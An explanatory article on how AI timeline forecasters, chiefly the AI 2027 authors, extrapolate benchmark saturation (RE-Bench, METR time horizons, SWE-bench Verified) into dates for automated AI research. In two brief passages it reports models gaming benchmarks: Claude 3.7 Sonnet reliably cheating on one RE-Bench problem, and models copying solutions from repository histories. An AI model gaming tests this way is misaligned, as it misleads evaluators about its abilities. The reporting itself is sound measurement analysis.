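# How AI timeline forecasters extrapolate benchmark saturation

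## What the forecasters measure and what they want to predict

An AI timeline forecast estimates when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters often make one by extending a trend in benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with each other and sometimes with people. The best-known forecast of this type, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), appeared in April 2025 alongside AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might come to automate its own development. Its method, called "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the date when AI systems come close to the top score on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, and adds the time needed to get from that test to real work inside an AI company.

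The AI Futures Project produced the AI 2027 scenario. Its members include Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, and Eli Lifland, who says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that he came to specialise in the scenario's timelines and in what follows them. Nikola Jurkovic wrote the timelines forecast with Lifland and co-wrote one of the main studies it draws on. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave their own estimates. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) built RE-Bench and measures what AI systems can do unaided. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offers a forecasting model with 8 parameters as an alternative to the AI Futures Project's model, which has 33. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Metaculus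 runs a website where members of the public forecast events, and forecasters often cite its pooled estimates for comparison.

### Benchmarks, S-curves and saturation

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from history to genetics, followed a typical path for a benchmark, which Lee (2026) traces in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. Random guessing earns 25%. When the exam came out in 2020, GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3, the best model at the time, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, but later gains were smaller, with GPT-4o scoring 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 scoring 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

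Plotted against time, scores like these tend to form an S: flat at the bottom, steep in the middle, flat again at the top. The reason is that any one benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, express this in a formula that also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is a slope that reflects how widely the difficulty of its tasks varies. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model scores about 2% when its capability is four units below the benchmark's difficulty, 12% at two units below, 50% when they are equal, 88% at two units above and 98% at four units above. Two units of progress therefore add 10 points at the bottom, 38 in the middle and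 10 at the top. A forecaster who extended a straight line from the middle would predict scores that are too low at the bottom and too high at the top.

The formula does not include time. Scores follow an S-curve over time because capability has risen fairly steadily. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and found that frontier capability rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. The fit assumes that one number can sum up what a model can do, which they know is false. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. New benchmarks are also hard to forecast, because the position of the curve is very uncertain while every model still scores near zero. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably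 too high for this reason.

Saturation is the upper end of the S-curve, where scores are so near the top that the benchmark no longer separates better systems from worse. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) test for this statistically by checking whether the gap between the highest and fifth-highest model scores is larger than chance would produce. If it is not, and the scores are also near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow, the benchmark is saturated. If the top scores bunch together well below that level, they call this stagnation, which a new kind of model may break. The definition does not depend on whether models match human performance, since they can pass the human level and still differ measurably from each other.

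By this test, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks had saturated, the older ones more often. That count is uncertain because it depends on how the test adjusts for benchmark size. Akhtar and colleagues treated each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions, so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate the results. On a 10,000-question benchmark where the leaders score around 90%, differences under about 8 points then count as noise; with the full 10,000 questions, the limit would be under 1 point. When they used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although their ranking by saturation hardly changed.

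Lifland and Jurkovic define saturation differently, as an AI system reaching a fixed score of 1.5 on RE-Bench. A fixed score is easier to forecast and check, but the benchmark may still distinguish between models after one reaches it.

### RE-Bench

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering, the practical work of getting experiments to run well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists all seven. In one, the participant writes a kernel, a small program for a graphics chip, that computes running totals over 100 billion numbers, and the score depends on how fast it runs. In another, the participant gets a language model with scrambled embeddings (the table that converts pieces of text into numbers) and tries to recover as much of its original performance as possible. A third is to turn GPT-2,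 a small model from 2019, into a chatbot; a later model compares its answers with those of rival versions, and the score is the share of wins. The other four are to speed up a training script, predict the best settings for a large training run from much smaller ones, build a text predictor from a restricted set of operations, and get GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems in Rust.

None of these has a natural pass mark; a kernel, for example, can always run a little faster. RE-Bench therefore scores continuously and converts the raw results (seconds, prediction errors, win rates) to a common scale. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) takes 1 on this scale as the expert baseline. Scores can exceed 1, so the benchmark can register AI systems that outdo the experts.

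METR gave skilled professionals eight hours per problem and told them to score as high as they could. Lifland and Jurkovic report a median score of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Quadrupling the time raised the median more than fivefold, so the first hours on these problems yield little. Participants could use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues warn may have raised their scores.

For the AI 2027 forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic dropped two of RE-Bench's seven problems. A model could succeed by luck on the problem about predicting training settings, which matters when evaluators keep the best of many attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on the other, which restricted operations, and METR had not found a prompt that stopped it.

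### Time horizons

Every RE-Bench problem is rated at eight hours, so the benchmark is little use for measuring systems far below that level. METR's other measure, the time horizon, covers a much wider range. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate.

Kwa and colleagues began by timing people. Their 170 tasks include picking out the shell script from four file names (3 seconds), fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), writing a program to convert data from one format to another (56 minutes) and greatly speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies (8 hours). They used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's rated length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, or a researcher's estimate if there were no such times. The collection includes RE-Bench, scored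 as pass or fail. An AI system passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, while h and β are fitted separately for each AI system. The curve has the same S-shape as before, but task difficulty is now based on human completion time instead of the scores of other AI systems. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

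For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best publicly available model when AI 2027 was in preparation, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success but only 15 minutes at 80%, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Those two figures imply a slope β close to 1 (with natural logarithms), which simplifies the formula to h/(h + t). It gives a success rate of 59/74, or 80%, for a 15-minute task and 59/299, or about 20%, for a four-hour task.

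If a model fails a few very short tasks, the whole fitted curve flattens, which lengthens the model's 50% horizon and shortens its 80% horizon. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), other reasonable curves would cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Forecasts based on the 80% horizon, such as the AI 2027 timelines, are subject to that uncertainty.

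The measure is also easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems usually finish tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean the AI works for two hours. The AI's chance of success also varies from task to task, so it is not 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

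Task lengths are based on how long a capable newcomer to the job would take. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code to make a handful of real repairs to METR's own software. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. So an AI with an eight-hour horizon may replace much less than a day of an experienced employee's work.

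Like other benchmarks, this one runs out of hard tasks. METR's enlarged suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The error bars widen because too few failures remain to set an upper bound, whereas on MMLU the scores bunch under a ceiling. Lee reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Even so, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) called the trend in time horizons the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding.

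### The milestones

Lifland and Jurkovic try to predict when a superhuman coder will arrive. They define this as an AI system that can do every coding task in AI research as well as an AI company's best engineer and 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for every human research engineer, using 5% of its computing budget. A company with 200 research engineers could then run 6,000 copies, each finishing in one hour a job that takes the best engineer 30 hours. The definition covers writing and running the code for experiments, but not deciding which experiments are worth doing.

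Since December 2025 the AI Futures Project has used a milestone less demanding than the superhuman coder, called the Automated Coder. This is AI for which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For its calculations, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as AI that, working alone on 5% of the company's computing power, would get as much coding done as today's human coders would without AI. The definition drops the superhuman coder's requirements of thirtyfold speed and thirtyfold numbers. Humans might still add something useful at that point, since the definition compares AI alone with people alone. Forecast dates for the two milestones therefore refer to different events, and the Automated Coder should come earlier.

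Forecasters care about coding because AI research consists largely of experiments, which someone has to program. If AI does that work faster, researchers can try more ideas, some of those ideas produce better AI, and the better AI speeds up the next round. In AI 2027, this loop leads from automated coding to AI far beyond the best humans in about a year. The later AI Futures Model allows for much slower outcomes. Faster coding doesn't provide more chips to run experiments on, or what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. In that model, automating research as a whole also requires AI that matches the best human researchers in taste.

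A forecaster has to make three inferences to get from benchmark scores to a date for automated research. The first is when the benchmark will saturate, which the forecaster infers from past scores and the curve's shape and upper limit. The second is how long after saturation research will be automated. RE-Bench problems are self-contained and automatically scored, while daily work at an AI company involves large existing codebases and goals that nobody has fully specified, so the forecaster must estimate how many months this difference adds. The third is how fast progress will be. Time horizons have doubled more quickly since 2024 than before, and a forecaster who interprets this as self-reinforcing progress will expect automated research years earlier than one who interprets it as a one-time increase to a new steady pace.

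## Predicting when a benchmark will saturate

### The RE-Bench extrapolation

To estimate when AI systems would saturate RE-Bench, Lifland and Jurkovic extended the record scores along an S-curve until they reached 1.5. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet held the record, with a score of about 0.6 on the five problems they kept. It got this score with best-of-K, in which a model attempts each problem several times and only its best attempt counts.

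Their scoring rules came from a forecasting survey by AI Digest. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, a prediction market on one of the survey's questions, reproduces them. The rules permit best-of-K, which means keeping the best of K attempts, because the human participants could also check their scores as they worked. An AI system's computing power may not cost more than a human would be paid to do the same job.

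Lifland and Jurkovic set the threshold at 1.5 because that score beats about 95% of the human attempts, and they think the best human would average about that much across the problems. They also wanted the threshold to be reachable, so they set it somewhat below 1.67, the average midpoint of METR's estimates of the highest achievable score on each problem.

The curve they fitted is logistic:

score = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

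L is the ceiling, t is the date, m is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling, and k is the slope. The formula is easier to use when rearranged:

ln(score / (L − score)) = k(t − m)

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which rises in a straight line by k each year. The time from one score to another is therefore the difference between their log-odds, divided by k. With a ceiling of 2.0, a score of 0.6 has log-odds of ln(0.6/1.4), or −0.85, and a score of 1.5 has log-odds of ln(1.5/0.5), or 1.10, a difference of 1.95. If k were 1.3 a year (a number chosen only for illustration), the score would take a year and a half to rise from 0.6 to 1.5 and would reach 1.5 in the second half of 2026.

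| Assumed ceiling | Log-odds distance from 0.6 to 1.5 | Years at a slope of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 1.70 | 1.3 |
| 2.0 | 1.95 | 1.5 |
| 1.75 | 2.44 | 1.9 |
| 1.67 | 2.76 | 2.1 |
| 1.4 | none | never |

A real fit re-estimates the slope for each ceiling, because changing the ceiling also changes the log-odds of past scores. Lowering the ceiling makes the past rise in log-odds steeper, which cancels part of the delay that the lower ceiling causes.

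Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and their curve reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 moved the date by about half a year. METR's estimates of the ceiling averaged 1.67, and the only reason they gave for centering theirs on 2.0 was that the true limit is unknown. Their distribution puts only about a 9% chance on a ceiling below 1.67. They expected the curve to rise slightly too fast, since METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. They also warned that the 80% range on their chart reflected only their uncertainty about the ceiling.

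### Objections to the fit

A computational physicist who went through the forecast's code objected that nobody can infer the ceiling of a logistic curve from its early part. While scores are far below the ceiling L, the logistic formula is nearly the same as L × e^(k(t − m)), which is exponential growth. Doubling L and moving the midpoint m later gives almost the same early curve, so early scores fit both curves about equally well. When the critic let a fitting program choose the ceiling, the result put RE-Bench close to its maximum already, at a score of around 0.6. The critic did not believe this result and meant it to show that the data could not determine the ceiling.

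The critic also discounted the finding that the ceiling hardly affects the saturation date, because Lifland and Jurkovic had tried only ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25, all well above the threshold of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the score would never reach the threshold. This is correct, but METR's problem-by-problem estimates were some evidence against a ceiling that low. A ceiling of 1.67 was a more realistic worry, and at the illustrative slope it would delay saturation by about seven months.

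A more serious objection was that the simulation behind the published forecast did not use the fitted curve. Instead, it drew the saturation date from ranges the forecasters had chosen by hand. Lifland and the FutureSearch forecasters gave an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic gave one from August 2025 to November 2026. The curve's interval ran only from early 2026 to early 2027.

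Lifland replied that the fit had "informed" the estimates. The critic had at first said that the write-up left out the hand-set ranges, but then found them in a table, withdrew the charge of falsehood and apologized. The critic still argued that readers would think the curve's output went into the model. That complaint seems fair. The forecasters had good reason to use wider ranges than those from a fit that allowed for only one kind of error, but the saturation date then depended mainly on their judgment. The quality of the logistic fit therefore made little difference to the strength of the AI 2027 forecast.

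### How well crowds predicted scores

In a survey around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked people to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which reviewed the results, describes the 421 respondents as mostly junior and reports that half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The respondents' median forecasts for the five benchmarks related to AI research were as follows.

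| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in Python projects) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting scores were soon out of date because OpenAI's o3 raised the SWE-bench Verified record to 71.7% and the FrontierMath record to 24%. AI Digest updated the scores several weeks after the survey opened, so some respondents had already reasoned from the old ones.

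On Cybench, some respondents judged that the tasks were hard and did not extrapolate the trend. Many also expected AI companies not to publicize high scores, because a model that did well might attract scrutiny as a hacking tool. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents knew that companies were working hard to raise their scores. Some argued that scores were in the steep middle of an S-curve and would soon approach the top, which they put at around 90%, but the highest score was about 81%. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest but were not noticeably more or less accurate.

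Smaller groups did worse on the same RE-Bench question. The 16 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024) estimated 0.93. In Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2025), ten forecasters in a community run by Harvard's AI Safety Student Team had a median of 1.45 in February 2025, and the middle half of their distribution ran from 1.20 to 1.65, above the true result. Traders on Manifold in May 2025 put 40% on a score below 1.0, 19% on 1.0 to 1.2, and 40% on anything higher. The survey's near-perfect median was therefore partly luck, since groups with access to much the same information disagreed by half a point.

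The survey's background material lists a maximum score for each of the seven problems. These range from 1.25 to 2.53 and average 1.82, but a few respondents predicted an average score above 1.82 because they had not checked whether it was possible. Three of the maximums are below 1.5, so a system can average 1.5 only by scoring well above 1.5 on other problems.

Predicting a date tends to be harder than predicting a score, because near the ceiling a small error in the score becomes a large error in time. On Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), 15 forecasters arrived at 7 January 2026. At the end of 2025, the record was still nine points below 90%.

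Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025) uses the same threshold as AI 2027. The median forecast was 31 March 2027 in August 2025, with 13 forecasters. It had moved to 8 December 2027 by September, with 40 forecasters, and back to 30 July 2027 by late October, with 50. In that last forecast, the lower quartile was October 2026 and the upper was September 2028. All three medians were later than the fitted curve's date, and that lower quartile fell near the end of Jurkovic's interval.

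### RE-Bench results since 2025

Google's Gemini 3 Pro settled the survey question with a score of 1.13, which covers only five of the seven problems. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. Even so, the result already contradicts an earlier paper's forecast of a score of 1 in 2027, which Lifland and Jurkovic had cited and called too conservative.

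It also allows a rough check of the S-curve. With a ceiling of 2.0, the rise from 0.6 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later is 1.11 in log-odds. Reaching 1.5 requires another 0.84, which would take nine months at the same pace. With a ceiling of 1.75, the year's rise is 1.25, and the remaining 1.19 would take eleven months. Both dates fall in late 2026, so the fitted forecast was on track at the end of 2025.

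Later results use a different scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists pass rates from the run logs that METR published for its time-horizon research. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97% of its attempts, so this version of the test is nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62%, GPT-5 passed 38% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 3%.

However, a pass rate of 0.97 is not equivalent to a score of 0.97, and it cannot show whether a model has reached a score of 1.5. The pass mark is the average human score after about eight hours, and scoring above it earns no extra credit. Suppose the pass mark on some problem is 0.7. A model that scores 0.8 on all ten attempts has a pass rate of 100%, but its best score is still 0.8. If another model scores 1.6 on three attempts and 0.3 on the other seven, its pass rate is only 30%, but its best-of-K score is 1.6. Gemini 3 Pro passed just 35% of its attempts, despite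 achieving the record score of 1.13 on the continuous scale.

Claude Opus 4.6 matched an eight-hour human effort almost every time, but its pass rate doesn't show how far it exceeded that level. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will AI outperform the best human expert on machine learning R&D?* gave an 84% chance that a system would score above 1.27 before 2027. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than Claude Opus 4.6 and may well have passed 1.5, but pass rates cannot show whether Jurkovic's forecast, whose interval ended in November 2026, was right. Lifland's interval runs for another four years.

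### SWE-bench Verified and the blurred ceiling

RE-Bench has an uncertain ceiling because nobody knows how fast a kernel can run, but SWE-bench Verified seemed to have an obvious ceiling of 100%. Each of its 500 problems gives a model a description of a real bug and the code from before the fix. The model writes its own fix without seeing the tests and succeeds if the repaired code passes all of them. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removed the faulty ones.

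Some faulty problems remained, but estimates of how many differ widely. Brand and Denain reviewed the benchmark for Epoch AI and considered the error rate low. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the earlier estimate at 5–10%, which implies a ceiling of 90–95%, about where the survey respondents placed it. In February 2026, after the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI published a less favorable audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. For example, one set of tests required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests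 checked for features that the description left out.

That makes about 82 bad problems, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any among the problems OpenAI did not audit. If models could not solve any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the slow progress toward 81% would look like ordinary saturation. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty problems were holding scores down, partly because models had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

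But models can solve seemingly impossible problems if the answers were in their training data. The benchmark's bugs and repairs are public, and AI companies train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model recalled from Django's release notes that a later version had added it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about the problems. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some original repairs, sometimes word for word.

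An Anthropic model later scored 93.9%. If OpenAI's count of bad problems is right, that model must have passed about 50 of the 82, either by reproducing memorized fixes or by guessing what the tests required. Scores would soon have passed a ceiling of 84% set by a forecaster in February. Faulty tests lower the ceiling for a model that hasn't seen the solutions, but contamination lets scores rise above it, so a logistic fit has no single correct ceiling, L.

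The past scores are uncertain too. In February 2026 Epoch AI improved the software it runs models in and raised their token limits, and the same models scored significantly higher. Anyone who combined the old and new results would have mistaken that increase for progress in the models. The tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026) had four maintainers of the underlying projects review models' fixes that had passed the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. They also accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, which define a perfect score.

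OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, which saturated faster. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that scores on the newer test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken, which would put the highest legitimate score near 70%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

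Auditing has become more systematic since then. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced a program of benchmark reviews at Epoch AI, which now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, its checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset of problems, where one exists. The second score would be the most useful to forecasters, who would no longer have to guess the ceiling, because a subset without broken problems has a ceiling close to 100%.

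## From a saturated benchmark to automated AI research

Some forecasters predict automated AI research directly from saturated benchmarks. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put a 60% chance on an AI system being able to train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, and 30% by the end of 2027. He based this mainly on public benchmark results. The best score on SWE-bench, the bug-fixing test, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On CORE-Bench, where an AI system has to get a published paper's code running and answer questions about the output, the best score rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025, when one of the benchmark's creators declared it solved.

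Clark acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws, so he relies on the trend across many of them. Combining benchmarks helps when their flaws are unrelated, but these share the flaw that someone else has already chosen the problem and a way to score the answer. Clark argues that this matters less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which takes more persistence than originality. He puts the chance of automated AI research at only 30% for 2027 because he thinks research also needs some creativity that AI has not yet shown in a major way. One of his examples, PostTrainBench, is far from saturated. In this benchmark, an AI agent has to train a small language model to do better on a given test. The best agents scored 25% to 28%, while the versions trained by the models' developers scored 51%.

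AI researchers made a weaker prediction two years earlier. Owen (2024) interviewed some of them for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, and most thought that solving the engineering tests of the time would greatly speed up their field. Their prediction leaves open the size of the gap between speeding up AI research and automating it, which the AI 2027 forecast tries to estimate.

### The seven gaps

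Lifland and Jurkovic divided the path from a saturated RE-Bench to a superhuman coder into seven gaps. Each ends at a milestone strictly harder than the one before, so an AI system has to cross them in order. At the first milestone, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on software projects that take a person about a month and come with clear instructions and automatic tests. The second milestone involves codebases 25 times larger. The third has no tests and only a vague description of what the project should deliver. The forecasters estimated how many months each gap would take if AI kept progressing at its 2024 pace.

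| Gap | What the AI must newly manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | No tests, vague goals | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The exact projects of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
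| Cost and speed | 30 times faster, 30 copies per engineer | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians (months) | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecasters estimated the time-horizon gap by extending a trend. The middle of Lifland's range for the 80% horizon of an AI that saturates RE-Bench is 2.7 hours, and the middle of the range for the milestone is 89 hours. That 33-fold increase is about five doublings, which would take 15 months at three months per doubling, close to the simulation's result of 18 months. Their three-month doubling time was shorter than their 4.5-month estimate of the current one, partly because they thought growth might be superexponential.

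They had much less evidence on feedback loops. Jurkovic estimated that best-of-K, which relies on automatic scoring, was worth four to eight months of progress on RE-Bench. If that was a third of the gap, the whole gap was 12 to 24 months, and Jurkovic expected the earlier milestones to have closed about half of it. METR's data on tidy and messy tasks suggested a lag of 7 or 15 months. Jurkovic's final median was 3 months, below all of these figures, mainly on the grounds that training on easily checked tasks might carry over to other tasks.

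The sums in the last row are not the forecasters' medians for the whole distance. Suppose two gaps each take 1, 3 or 9 months with equal probability. Each has a median of 3, so the medians add up to 6. But if the gaps are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 4, 4, 6, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 18, and their median is 10. This median is higher because one long gap makes the total long even if the other is short. If the two gaps were always equal, the totals would be 2, 6 and 18, and the median would be 6.

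The real estimates fall between these two cases. Their ranges are lopsided (Lifland's range for feedback loops is 0.8 to 45 months). The simulation draws from them with a correlation of 0.7, because an AI that is slow to cross one gap will probably be slow to cross others. So the median totals should be somewhat higher than the sums.

### From months of progress to calendar dates

Calendar time is shorter than this if AI speeds up AI research along the way. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI assistance speeds up only the algorithmic half. They expected algorithmic progress to be 5% to 60% faster than in 2024 by the time RE-Bench saturated. Once a superhuman coder existed, it would be 8.5 times faster in Lifland's median estimate and 5.5 times in Jurkovic's. Between those points the speedup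 grows exponentially:

v = v₀ × (v₁/v₀)^s

overall pace = (1 + v) / 2

Here s is the share of the total gap AI has crossed, and v₀ and v₁ are the speedups at the start and end. With a starting speedup of 1.17, from the middle of the forecasters' range, and Lifland's 8.5 at the end, v is about 3.2 at the halfway point. The overall pace rises from 1.1 times that of 2024 to 2.1 times at halfway and 4.75 times at the end, so 42.5 months of progress takes about 22 calendar months. With Jurkovic's numbers, 32.6 months of progress takes about 19. This simplified calculation leaves out the slower growth in computing power and research staff that the forecasters assumed for the end of the decade. It also leaves out the month or so they subtracted because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release.

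The full simulation gave median dates of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and January 2032 for FutureSearch. All three moved their final forecasts later, to 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively, to allow for factors the model left out.

In May 2025, after criticism of the model, Lifland revised it, and his median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change was to the speedups, which added eight months. The new version assumes that each doubling of total research effort yields the same amount of progress, so extra work brings diminishing returns. New assumptions about research staff added four months, and new ones about computing power added two. Uncertainty about how much progress comes from software added another two, but raising software's assumed share from 50% to 55% took off three. The effects do not add up exactly because each comes from a separate set of random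 simulations. The most likely year barely changed, from 2027 to a near tie between 2027 and 2028. Diminishing returns moved the median by more months than Lifland had allowed for any gap except the time horizon, although critics and readers paid most attention to the gaps.

### Why FutureSearch expected longer gaps

FutureSearch's total is 32 months longer than Lifland's, even though its time-horizon gap is the shortest of the three. Schwarz, who wrote up the company's reasoning, calls feedback loops the biggest point of disagreement. AI companies train models on feedback from human raters, models that imitate those raters, or automatic tests. If a project takes a person six months, people may need about that long to produce training examples or check the AI's work. Building an AI that can do such projects would then be hard to finish in much less than six months.

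RE-Bench offers some support for this. AI agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, versus 3.4 for human experts, and made much of their progress by adjusting settings and looking at the result. But the argument assumes that an AI has to train on projects as long and vague as the ones it will later do. Lifland expected that month-long projects would already contain many small tasks with poor feedback, so an AI that could complete them would have learned most of the skill.

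The FutureSearch forecasters also doubted that size trends are much use for forecasting AI performance on very large codebases. Lifland had treated the step up to these as roughly two more doublings in the amount of code. FutureSearch thought that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of half a million was too different from anything AI had done, and might require artificial training data that nobody knew how to make well. They expected the price of a given ability to fall about tenfold a year, while Lifland and Jurkovic relied on an Epoch AI estimate of fiftyfold. They thought the most likely source of unforeseen problems was teamwork, because a group of AI agents has to agree on an approach, divide up a project and combine the results.

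### Missing gaps and unautomated steps

One critic of the forecast doubted that anyone could list the gaps in advance. The critic argued that people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. AI companies also work directly on raising a benchmark score once their researchers see that current techniques can do it, according to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. Abilities that no benchmark measures would then improve more slowly than one would expect from the scores.

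One of the forecasters replied that earlier benchmarks had more obviously fallen short of what a superhuman coder needs, but granted that people had once made the same mistake about chess. The seventh gap does allow for surprises, and Lifland gave it 5.5 months, about an eighth of his total, but it is hard to see what evidence could support that number over one three times as large. The critic also noted that no gap covers coming up with new ideas. Automated research requires this ability, though a superhuman coder does not, because people still choose the experiments.

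Steve Newman made a different objection in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). Amdahl's law comes from computer engineering and gives the total speedup when only part of a job gets faster:

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If AI does 90% of research work 30 times faster, research as a whole goes 7.7 times faster, and speeding up that 90% further cannot make the whole more than 10 times faster. If AI can speed up all but 1% of the work, the limit is 100 times.

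Commenters pointed out that AI 2027's milestones require AI to beat people at every relevant task, including those hardest for AI, so no slow human step remains. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman agreed that he had misread the milestones but still found the very high speedups hard to believe.

The reply works for fully automated research, but a superhuman coder automates only the coding. For faster coding alone to speed up algorithmic progress 8.5 times, coding would have to make up at least 88% of the work. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to be at least as good as a typical researcher at choosing experiments, which makes their multiplier easier to defend. Amdahl's law also limits the earlier speedups that shorten 42.5 months to 22, because people still do part of the work during that period. Clark wrote in his newsletter,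 Import AI, that readers might be right to raise the law against his forecast too.

Applying the law requires a list of the steps in AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* provides a first version, which lists more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Forecasters could extrapolate the share of automated tasks instead of benchmark scores, although the ratings are judgments.

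### What AI could do in 2026

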